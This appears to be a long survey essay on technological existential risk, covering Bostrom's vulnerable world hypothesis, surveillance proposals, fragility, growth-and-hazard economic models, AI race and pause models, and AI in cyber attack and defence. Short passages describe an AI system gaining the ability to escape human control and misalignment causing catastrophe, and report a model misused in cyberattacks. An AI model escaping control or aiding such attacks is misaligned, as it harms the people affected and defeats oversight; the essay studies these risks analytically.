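Bostrom explains why the possibility that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere may not be a perfect example of Type-0, although it looks like one. Suppose careful calculation had put the risk at 1 per cent, and ten more years of study would have settled the question. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted to wait, but they would also have feared that Germany was building a bomb and that a 1 per cent risk might not deter Hitler. They might well have tested the bomb to keep him from having the only one.

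Bostrom classifies a disaster of this kind as Type-2a, even though nobody would have wanted to burn the atmosphere. His Type-0 requires that the people involved would have gone ahead even if they could have coordinated, but in the wartime case they went ahead because they could not coordinate. They imposed a risk of harm on the rest of the world rather than certain harm, but their incentives were like those of a government considering a first strike.

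The distinction matters for the substitution test because kinder leaders make no difference if the danger is unknown. If everyone knows about it, and kind leaders have replaced both Roosevelt and Hitler, there is no war to win and little reason to hurry. Replacing only the American leaders might not have changed the decision. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone meant 23 million expected deaths, fewer than the war caused. A decent person could have reached the wrong answer this way, because the arithmetic leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

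Bostrom notes that a race to build superintelligent machines could put a leading developer in a similar position, where it must choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a related "state of vulnerability", which society enters once an AI system has enough ability and access to escape human control, or could get them by itself. Misalignment or a malfunction could then set off a disaster. By Bostrom's definitions, such a disaster would be bad luck only if the developers would have built the system even without rivals.

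### Changing technology or changing people

Removing any one of the hypothesis's conditions could in principle stabilize the world. People could restrict technological development, reduce the variety of human motives, police individuals far more effectively, or govern relations between states far more effectively. Bostrom thinks the first two have limited promise.

Giving up technological development would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic, and that if it did succeed, the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour giving up particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which would make nuclear power slightly cheaper but could make bombs easier to build. He would also like protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones, which he calls differential technological development.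 But if adequate protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, this would only delay the danger.

Changing people's motives would amount to applying the substitution test as a policy. For Type-1, Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He expects much less than a proportional reduction because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. Suppose the number could be anything from one to 100,000, and that each tenfold range (one to ten, ten to a hundred and so on) is equally likely. If 1,000 people are willing to attack, that is enough in three of the five ranges, so the chance of devastation is 60 per cent. Halving the number to 500 lowers the chance only to about 54 per cent.

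For Type-2b, Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a certain share of their annual income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. Judging by how little most people give to global charity, he thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half the population. If people became so much more altruistic that this threshold rose to 2 per cent, the change would prevent only the disasters in which the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent. He concedes that people may give up more to avoid causing harm than to do good, so the actual threshold could be higher than he estimates.

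The Type-2a case is more hopeful because it may involve only two governments, or a handful. Making even a few powerful states more peaceful could help a great deal and, though difficult, is easier than converting nearly every fanatic on Earth. Changing the intentions of those who control a technology is therefore most useful when they are few and well known.

### Policing and global governance

A stable world would need policing that almost never fails. If one person in a million wants to destroy a city and can easily do so, there are about 8,000 such people today. If police stopped 99 per cent of them, about 80 would still attack. Threats of punishment would not help much, because some attackers do not mind dying.

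Bostrom describes a surveillance system that might be enough, which he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Computers analyse the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects, and send anything suspicious to officers, who can ask for an explanation or send a drone or a police unit. The tag blurs intimate parts of the body, and other people watch the officers to prevent abuse. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output at $140 per person a year. He says that the tag's Orwellian name is deliberate.

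Such a system takes years to build, but a blogger might explain within days how to misuse a newly published discovery. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off until needed. He acknowledges that this would make what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism" possible.

Domestic surveillance does not stop a government from launching its own missiles, and it might increase the danger by strengthening governments that are already hostile to one another. To prevent such attacks, Bostrom thinks the world needs an institution that can impose agreements on states even when their security is at stake. It could order states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and inspect them closely, or keep its own arsenal in case one of them cheated. For the purposes of his hypothesis, the institution would not have to be democratic and could be a single superpower strong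 enough to impose its will on the rest.

Bostrom doubts that countries would set up such an institution once the danger was obvious. During the Cold War everyone could see the danger, but governments managed only limited disarmament after decades of effort and spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons. He mentions one success, the agreement to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals, but those chemicals had substitutes and no country depended on them for its defence.

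Bostrom argues that surveillance and global governance together would stabilize most vulnerabilities. Type-0 vulnerabilities, which he calls "surprising strangelets", are an exception by his own definitions. People would bring about a Type-0 disaster even if they were well coordinated, so a world government could prevent it only by being more cautious than the experimenters.

### Does the urn contain a black ball?

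Bostrom calls the truth of his hypothesis an open question. He assumes for the sake of argument that the urn contains a black ball, and doesn't show that it does. The image makes disaster seem inevitable because, on that assumption, someone who keeps drawing will eventually draw the black ball. But Bostrom says that even if the hypothesis is true, civilization may survive by changing the conditions that make it vulnerable.

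No invention has yet destroyed civilization, but this is only weak evidence that no black ball exists, just as the decades without a nuclear war are only weak evidence that the risk of one is low. This record rules out a high risk per invention, but not a lower risk that is still worth worrying about. The hypothesis also gives no date, so no period of safety could refute it.

A simple urn also leaves out how one invention can change the danger of another. An engineered virus is a much smaller threat to people who already have a cheap vaccine against it. Bostrom allows for this by saying that a vulnerability opens when the dangerous technology appears and closes when affordable protection does. He also suggests imagining some of the balls tied together with string, so that pulling one out drags others with it. With these changes, the hypothesis becomes the claim that at some point protection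 will come too late or not at all. This is more plausible than a technology that is fatal in all circumstances, but judging it requires comparing attack with defence, and the urn model offers no way to do that.

### The danger of the remedy

The panopticon would stop attacks on cities and otherwise leave people alone if well-meaning people ran it, but a despot could use it to make rebellion almost impossible. The system would therefore replace a risk that hardly depends on who governs with one that depends almost entirely on who governs. The system would also last, so the risk of tyranny would accumulate. If a world government had a 1 per cent chance each year of falling to a tyrant whom nobody could remove, permanent tyranny would be more likely than not within about 70 years.

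Bostrom himself warns that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He also considers rulers who use AI police to kill much of their own population, though he thinks automation might also make them rich enough to see no need to. One of his two main replies is that designers could require several independent groups to give permission before anyone used the system, and could limit what each group saw. His other main reply is that a careful project started in calm times might forestall a more brutal one that a frightened government would otherwise start during a crisis.

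These replies are partly convincing, but the safeguards are untested on anything like this scale, and the groups that have to give permission may not stay independent of a government that watches all of them. Bostrom also says that the strength of his argument is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Someone who gives the hypothesis a 10 per cent chance of being true, and such a system a 50 per cent chance of ending in tyranny, has little reason to build it.

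Bostrom gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government. He claims only to have found one more reason in their favour, which people should weigh against the familiar objections. Readers have often mistakenly taken him to be recommending the panopticon. This is understandable, because he states in his summary for policymakers that a general capacity to deal with easy mass destruction would require worldwide surveillance in real time, and he spends far more space on why such measures might be necessary than on how they could go wrong.

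### Ćirković's alternatives

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković looks for ways to reduce the danger without such a powerful controller. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as a matter of luck and then tries to manage the results. He argues that it would make more sense to look inside the urn, find the black balls and leave them there. Strategy games often contain a "tech tree", a chart of which inventions lead to which others, and Ćirković wants researchers to draw one for the real world. He compares these researchers to a car mechanic, who does not need to know every part but has a good mental picture of how groups of parts work together and which tend to fail.

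A map like this would help with dangers that engineers can foresee, such as cheaper uranium enrichment. But mechanics learn which parts fail by seeing many broken cars, and nobody has seen a civilization broken by its own technology. The map could also be dangerous. If nuclear bombs had been as easy to make as in Bostrom's story, Szilard would have found the black ball on his walk, and his discovery would have supplied most of what was needed to build a bomb. Ćirković answers doubts about feasibility by listing experts who wrongly declared something impossible, including Orville Wright, who said that no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris. These examples show that sceptics can be wrong, but they are hardly evidence that a complete map is possible.

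Ćirković also wants to reduce the apocalyptic residual. He names his theory after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Red Guards beat her father to death, and she comes to despise humanity so much that she invites aliens to invade. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism, meaning both repressive regimes and the ideologies behind them, radicalizes a significant fraction of the people who would destroy the world. If so, surveillance could create a vicious circle in which repression produces more fanatics and governments respond with more repression.

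A character in a novel is weak evidence for this, and the real cases are mixed. Kaczynski and the members of Aum Shinrikyo grew up or lived in democracies, although Aum was a fairly totalitarian organization. Bostrom's calculation also suggests that the vicious circle would matter less than Ćirković fears, because if halving the number of fanatics reduces the risk only slightly, doubling it increases the risk only slightly too. Ćirković can answer that even a small reduction gives humanity more time, and that some attacks may need a minimum number of people working together.

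Ćirković defends Bostrom against critics on surveillance. He argues that Bostrom's measures would increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat, so a mild threat would justify only mild measures. This argument works for dangers that people can measure beforehand, but not for the standby system, which governments would have to build before they knew whether there was a threat or how large it was.

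### Manheim's fragile world

The debate so far concerns what to do about a black ball, but David Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) that civilization could collapse without one. New technologies may each be harmless or even beneficial, but people build them on top of one another until the whole structure is too fragile to survive a shock. Manheim presents this as a fifth kind of vulnerability, and it fits Bostrom's formal hypothesis, which refers to a set of capabilities rather than a single fatal invention.

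If a system needs all its parts, and each part fails independently with a certain probability, the chance that the system fails is one minus the product of the chances that each part works:

chance of failure = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − Fₙ)

If a system needs all ten of its parts to work, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the system has about a 1 per cent chance of failing that year. With a thousand such parts the chance is about 63 per cent, although each part is just as reliable. Manheim illustrates this with farming. An efficient farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and if a horse died the family could borrow a neighbour's. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, computer chips and remote servers, and if one of these fails, it may fail for all the neighbours too.

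A simple calculation like this exaggerates the danger, because most systems can do without some of their parts for a while. Manheim says fragility can end in global collapse only if three further conditions hold. People must be unable to return to simpler methods, perhaps because they have scrapped the old machines and the workers who understood them have retired. Failures must be rare enough for people to keep adding complexity well past the point of safety. And one failure must either cause others or affect many systems at once. The last condition is easy to overlook. After the Japanese tsunami of 2011, carmakers discovered that their various suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut down.

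Competition makes the problem worse. A firm that goes bankrupt loses only what it owns, even if its failure stops production across a whole industry, so it spends less on backups than would be best for everyone. Moderate spending can even backfire if it prevents small failures but not large ones, because people then get fewer warnings and go on building.

Policing would not help, since nobody is trying to cause a collapse. For the same reason, Manheim thinks making people's motives more uniform would do little. Well-meaning managers might spend more on backups to protect strangers, which would remove part of the risk, but they would often not know where the weak points were. Manheim recommends investing in technologies that make systems more resilient, and thinks restricting some development and governing it globally could also help.

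He calls his premises assumptions and says that the hypothesis fails if certain of them are false. One is that at least one vital system, such as agriculture or communications, will continue to become more efficient at the cost of resilience. Another is that weak points will stay hard to find. Recent experience supports the idea of shared failures better than the idea of collapse. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights, but airlines and hospitals were mostly working again within days. They recovered because electricity, telephones and the people who could repair the machines were still available. Recovery would be much harder if a failure took those away as well.

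## From 2019: models of how technological growth changes the risk

Bostrom and Manheim both expect new technology to make civilization more vulnerable unless people change something else. Several economists have asked whether this still holds for the total danger over the whole future, and some conclude that faster growth would make humanity safer. The economists use the hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet.

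At a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, civilization has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 years. The general formula is

survival = e^(−H)

where H, the cumulative hazard, is the sum of the yearly hazard rates (here 1,000 × 0.001 = 1). If the hazard rate stays fixed at any level above zero, H grows without limit and a catastrophe is certain sooner or later. But if it starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every 50 years, H never gets above about 0.072, so long-run survival is about 93 per cent. The decline has to be fast enough, though. If the rate takes 100 years to halve, another 200 to halve again and another 400 after that, H still grows without limit.

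Suppose that the hazard rate halves because of new technology, such as better vaccines, and that inventors everywhere start working twice as fast. If the danger depends only on which technologies exist, civilization spends half as long at each dangerous stage, so H falls to about 0.036 and long-run survival rises to about 96 per cent. Bostrom called this kind of danger state risk. Nuclear arsenals are an example, since every year with them brings another chance of war. But if each discovery carries its own risk, which Bostrom called step risk, faster inventors take the same risks in half the time, and survival stays at 93 per cent. The first atomic test would have carried such a risk if the atmosphere could burn.

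The difference matters most to anyone who wants to halt all invention, because doing so would end step risk but leave state risk unchanged. In this example, state risk would stay at 0.1 per cent a year forever, which again gives a 37 per cent chance of surviving each millennium.

### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed a reason the hazard rate might eventually fall, in a paper whose abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk and growth* (2019). He suggested that we may be living in a "time of perils", with enough technology to destroy ourselves but not enough wealth to spend much on safety. In *securing posterity*, an essay in Works in Progress, he wrote that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". Trammell and Aschenbrenner later rebuilt the model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) and defended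 a more careful version of this claim.

In their model, technology at level A lets people consume at most A. They actually consume a fraction x of that and give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a dangerous industrial process or paying for disease monitoring. The hazard rate is

hazard = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ sets the overall scale. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is above zero, so technology always makes the world more dangerous if people do nothing about it. This concedes a good deal to the technology-centred view. They also assume that β is larger than α, which means that people can always buy back the lost safety without becoming poorer. With the values in their simulation, α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard if everyone consumes as much as possible. If people keep consumption at its old level instead, x falls to a half and the hazard is 2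 × ¼, or half of what it was.

Whether people would choose this depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as they get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with a number, γ. A second car adds less to someone's life than the first did, but staying alive matters as much to a rich person as to a poor one. In this model, a poor society therefore spends nothing on safety, and its hazard rate rises with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, it gives up a growing share of its consumption for safety, and the hazard rate eventually falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after a similar idea about inequality.

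The result depends on γ. If γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life, and the hazard rate falls fast enough for civilization to have some chance of lasting. If γ is exactly 1, the rate falls too slowly, and if γ is below 1, it settles above zero. In the last two cases catastrophe is eventually certain, even though the people in charge choose what is best by their own standards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several studies that put γ above 1.

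Their simulation starts in 1949, with technology growing by 2 per cent a year and γ at 1.5. They set today's hazard rate at 0.1 per cent, using a much-quoted figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. The hazard rate peaks in about 2049, and humanity's chance of long-run survival from today is about 65 per cent. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the values to make the curve easy to see, so its dates are not a forecast.

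There is some evidence for the mechanism. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the rising share of spending that goes to health and the growth of research on alternative energy. Health spending is weak evidence because most of it protects whoever pays, while a country that pays to prevent a global catastrophe also protects everyone else for free.

### The benevolent planner

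Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model has a single planner who sets safety policy for the whole world and wants its people to do well. This in effect applies the substitution test, and a 35 per cent chance of catastrophe remains, which seems to favour the technology-centred view. But the planner is impatient, and values welfare next year about 2 per cent less than welfare now. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that cutting this discount rate improves safety about as much as raising the level of technology in the same proportion. Halving the rate would therefore improve safety roughly as much as 35 years of growth, so even among well-meaning controllers it matters a good deal how much they care about the future.

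The planner also has no rivals. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the 2019 draft, one commenter objected that even rich governments may buy dangerous weapons because they fear conquest. The objection is serious because the Cold War powers bought most of their warheads while getting richer. Race models, such as the one in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), drop the single planner.

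Harris (2023), in *Summary*, outlines a different objection from the philosopher David Thorstad. The early version tied danger to how much people consume. Thorstad argued that engineered germs and hostile machines come from technology, so people could stop consuming more without getting rid of them. The 2024 version ties danger to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it avoids the objection.

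They also show that their conclusion can fail if protection improves with time but does not speed up when technology does, as might be true of treaties and trust between governments. For example, if the hazard rate is technology divided by the square of the number of years elapsed, total risk stays finite as long as technology grows more slowly than that number. If technology grows faster, total risk is infinite, so speeding it up could make an otherwise avoidable catastrophe certain. Bostrom expects technology to outrun institutions, which is close to this case, so much of his disagreement with the economists is about whether institutions improve with wealth or only with time.

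Step risk further weakens the case for speed. If doubling the pace exactly doubles the hazard rate, speed makes no difference to long-run survival, as in the 93 per cent example. If it quadruples the hazard rate, perhaps because hurried laboratories interfere with one another, H doubles to about 0.144 and long-run survival drops to about 87 per cent. A planner can offset some of this added risk by spending more on safety as growth speeds up. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the same spending covers every experiment at once. That is true of testing sewage for new diseases, which protects against several risky laboratories, but not of safety cabinets, which each laboratory has to buy for itself.

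Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude, in the abstract of a new version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, took the paper to mean that slowing down usually makes disaster more likely. But according to a passage it quotes, the safest growth rate can be finite, and above that rate slowing down makes people safer. The model also concerns growth in all technologies together, so it gives no reason to speed up the development of engineered viruses or to oppose rules on their use.

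### Pausing to learn

The growth models cover centuries, but some recent work applies the same arithmetic to a few months of AI development. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, imagines a laboratory where AI can already do all the software engineering. At full speed, the laboratory takes 18 months to build a system that beats top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75 per cent chance of losing control of AI in the process. Gan takes that figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

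A pause stops step risk, but state risk continues because existing models stay in use. A pause is therefore worthwhile only if the laboratory learns something that makes later models safer. Gan supposes that a regulator caps the monthly hazard at roughly 1 per cent and lets no milestone slip by more than a year, in case a rival catches up. Without new safety research, the final model's hazard would be 57 times too high, so it must halve nearly six times. If the laboratory put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the whole reduction would take about 17 months. The regulator allows 30 months, so both limits could still be met if research were only a little over half as productive as Gan assumes. The laboratory also needs computing power for development, so the real margin is narrower.

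Computing power keeps growing during the pause, which helps. If it quadruples in a year, a laboratory that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use many of the others for safety. Under one such plan, Gan's chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent. But no one has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, so these figures follow from the forecasters' judgments and are not evidence for them.

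In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) finds that the laboratory should do a relatively large part of its safety work early. In growth models, by contrast, it tends to be best to spend more on safety as society gets richer. The results differ partly because the danger in Gan's model ends after a known period, so knowledge gained early gives protection for more of that period. Moving computing power from customers to safety work lowers the risk from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the original danger was smaller.

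The catastrophe in both papers is mainly misalignment, which can happen without anyone intending it. The laboratory obeys the regulator, and rivals appear only as a deadline, so Gan's model leaves out most bad intentions but still has a large risk to reduce.

### Jones's dilemma

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, took the danger as given and asked how much of it would be worth accepting. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, a working paper published in a journal in 2024) begins with an AI that, for each year people use it, raises consumption by 10 per cent but brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Jones stresses that he made these figures up.

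Americans' choices about risky jobs and safety equipment imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to them, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 per cent chance of losing everything therefore costs about 6 per cent of consumption, less than the 10 per cent gain, and it makes sense to start. As people grow richer they value life more highly compared with consumption, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. In general, they should stop when

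value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ extinction rate

If γ is 1, the value of life rises slowly, and people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk. If the danger were 2 per cent a year, they should never start, because in the first year they would lose 12 per cent and gain only 10.

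Jones then considers a single gamble. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting in return for faster growth, or for an immediate "singularity" in which consumption becomes infinite. In two of the columns, AI also halves the yearly death rate, so people live 200 years on average instead of 100.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Singularity | Singularity, longer lives |
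|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little more risk than fast growth does, because beyond a certain point extra consumption adds almost nothing to people's well-being. Longer lives justify far more risk because their value does not diminish in the same way. Jones describes them as "in the same units" as the risk of dying.

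A planner with γ at 3 who cares more about future generations, and so discounts the future much less, will accept only a 0.9 per cent risk for a singularity that doesn't lengthen lives, but a 91 per cent risk for one that does, because all later generations would live longer too. The 91 per cent figure looks more like a reason to doubt the model than advice to follow. Jones points out that his planner treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and that many people disagree. They have a good reason, since the survivors of a disaster can have children and rebuild. The model also leaves out any way to get the longer lives without taking the risk.

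Jones left out safety research and the option of waiting. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, published online, added pauses. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, its author found that pausing was the best choice in some cases. Jones turned to safety spending in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, where, according to Gan, he ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should pay for the research. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) also find that a planner with γ above 1 tolerates very little risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow. They add that if AI runs the world and does nothing about existential risk, faster growth raises the hazard rate.

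Nobody in Jones's model wants to hurt anyone, and the planner's motives don't affect how dangerous the AI is. But values determine how much of that danger people accept. Two well-meaning planners who agree on all the facts can choose very different chances of extinction, 33 per cent and 4 per cent, because they disagree about what wealth is worth. Jones notes that the poorer people are, the more reason they have to gamble. Someone has to choose for everyone, so replacing a greedy controller with a kind one still leaves open how much risk to take.

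### When more investment favours the defender

Economists usually combine attack and defence in a single hazard rate. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) separate them and ask how the offence-defence balance changes when both sides increase their investment together. This balance is how much investment a successful attack takes compared with preventing or surviving one.

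Garfinkel and Dafoe start with armies. A small force cannot guard a whole border, so an attacker can gather troops at a weak point and break through. If both armies grow, the attacker does better at first, because more troops can get through the gap. Eventually the defender has enough soldiers to hold the line everywhere, and the attacker loses the advantage of surprise. France did not extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German army took advantage of this in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have defended itself better if both countries had spent twice as much.

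Software has gaps too. A "zero-day" is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the software's makers do not. Suppose that a program has N flaws, and that the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D. The defender repairs everything it finds, so the attacker can expect to keep

zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

If an attacker and a defender independently search a system with 100 flaws and each finds ten, the attacker will have found, on average, nine that the defender missed. That number rises to 25 if each finds 50, then falls to nine if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100. Better search tools therefore help attackers until each side can find half of the flaws, and help defenders after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

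The pattern requires a limited number of places to attack and a defender who wins wherever both sides make a full effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets these conditions. They also assume that programmers add no new flaws during the search. If the two sides use similar tools and tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better than the formula suggests.

Intentions enter the model through A, the effort attackers make. If nobody wanted to break into computers, A would be zero and unrepaired flaws would cause no attacks, as in Singer's formula. But in the model, danger can also rise or fall while everyone's intentions stay the same, because both sides get better tools.

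### AI in cyber attack and defence

When Garfinkel and Dafoe discussed automated searches for flaws, people still did most of the work. AI has since provided a practical test of their model. In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The systems found 86 per cent of the flaws the organizers had planted, up from 37 per cent in the semi-final a year earlier, and repaired 68 per cent, up from 25. Such progress should eventually favour defenders, though planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

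Attackers have also benefited. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organizations. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

In March 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, but had produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts. A month later Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had succeeded well over a hundred times in a similar test. The company withheld the model from general release and gave selected companies access so that they could repair their own software. It also said that more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired. These are a developer's claims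 about its own product, and many of the flaws were too new for anyone to have repaired them. Even so, the reports point to a weakness in the 2019 model, which treats a flaw as repaired as soon as the defender finds it.

The formula can allow for this. If defenders repair in time only half of the flaws they find, the attacker keeps about 50 instead of nine when each side finds 90 out of 100. When each finds all 100, the attacker still keeps 50. If defenders repair half or less of what they find, better search tools for both sides never start to favour the defence. Repairs are also useless until people install them. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 spread to more than 200,000 computers through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months before.

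The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore supports the first half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern better than the second. AI finds flaws that people had missed for years, which suggests that defenders were still far from finding them all. Defenders may eventually do so, but only if AI speeds up repairs as much as it has sped up searching, and if programmers using AI do not add flaws faster than others remove them.

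A developer can also give the tools to one side first. If defenders find and repair 80 flaws out of 100 while attackers find ten, the attackers can still use two. If the attackers get the better tools and find 80 while defenders repair ten, the attackers can still use 72.

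## 2019 to 2026: harm from competition among actors who mean none

A tool that finds flaws in a government's own software will also find them in a rival's, so a government that builds such a tool for protection looks much like one preparing to attack. This is an example of the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950 and Jervis developed in 1978. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, whether or not it means to.

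Private citizens can usually protect themselves without threatening others. Jervis notes that window bars worry only burglars. But before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and the same ships could raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. He overlooked Germany's colonies and merchant ships, which the British navy could seize.

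Jervis thought that the fear of exploitation drives the dilemma more than anything else. Suppose a country gets 4 points if both sides disarm, 3 if it alone stays armed, 2 if both stay armed and 1 if it alone disarms. It should disarm if it thinks the other side is more likely than not to disarm. But if disarming alone would mean conquest, and we count that as −10 instead of 1, it should disarm only if it is more than about 92 per cent sure that the other side will too.

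These numbers already reflect goodwill, because each country prefers peace to an advantage, as in the stag hunt. In the harsher prisoner's dilemma, each side would most like to be the only one with weapons. Replacing greedy leaders with well-meaning ones in effect turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, which leaves only the fear of being cheated as a reason to arm.

Fear can also stop people from noticing the peaceful option. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The writer compared the outcomes if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did, and recommended building. He never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build one.

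### A race between two teams

Rivals can also endanger everyone simply by hurrying. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The model has four quantities:

- **Capability (c)** is a team's skill at building AI, a random number between 0 and µ.
- **Safety (s)** runs from 1 (every precaution) to 0 (none).
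- **The importance of skill (µ)** shows how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 1, dropping every precaution gains a team as much as the whole gap between the least and the most skilful.
- **Enmity (e)** is how much a team minds losing. It values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

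Take two teams that have no idea how skilful either of them is. If both take equal care, each wins half the time. If one cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because the AI works with probability s and the team cares by e who owns it. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs a little more risk for nothing. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

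s × e / µ = ½, so s = µ / 2e

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the teams take every precaution if the formula gives a higher value. When µ and enmity are both 1, each team settles at a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If µ stays at 1, the chance of disaster falls to 33 per cent when enmity is 0.75 and to zero when it is 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when the teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with µ at 1:

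| Enmity | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is more dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities. The leader then cuts its safety precautions until the other team would no longer gain by taking even fewer. If enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, the leader takes only a fifth of the possible precautions. A smaller lead means fewer precautions, so a close race is the most dangerous.

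The middle column is the most troubling for anyone who relies on good intentions, because the risk there falls only to about a third as enmity approaches zero. In this version, weaker teams take less care than stronger ones, so a team that insisted on full safety would often lose to a less careful rival. Teams this friendly could presumably agree to be careful, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest such agreements, but the calculation leaves out bargaining.

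More competitors usually increase the risk. When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, increasing their number to five raises the risk from 50 to 80 per cent at full enmity and from zero to 60 per cent at half enmity.

Even a kind team could have an enmity e close to 1 if it believed that its rival would use AI to enslave people. So replacing both teams with well-meaning ones reduces the danger only if each recognizes that the other means well. The model also has no government to impose rules, and it assumes that every precaution slows development, which is not always true of real engineering. Nobody has measured µ or e for any actual laboratory. The model shows that rivalry can lead to disaster even if nobody wants one, but it can't show how likely this is.

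### The last step before the harm

If a team in this race caused a disaster, an investigator who looked only at its laboratory would call it an accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticized this kind of reasoning in 2019, arguing that people who sort harms into misuse and accidents tend to look only at the last step in a chain of causes, and so recommend remedies for that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for criminals. The chain is often much longer, and governments can also intervene at earlier steps.

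One of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's cases was the death of Elaine Herzberg. A self-driving Uber test car hit her in Arizona in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Commentators first blamed the car's vision, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe reported in February 2019 that the car had detected her in time to stop and that engineers had turned off its emergency braking. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

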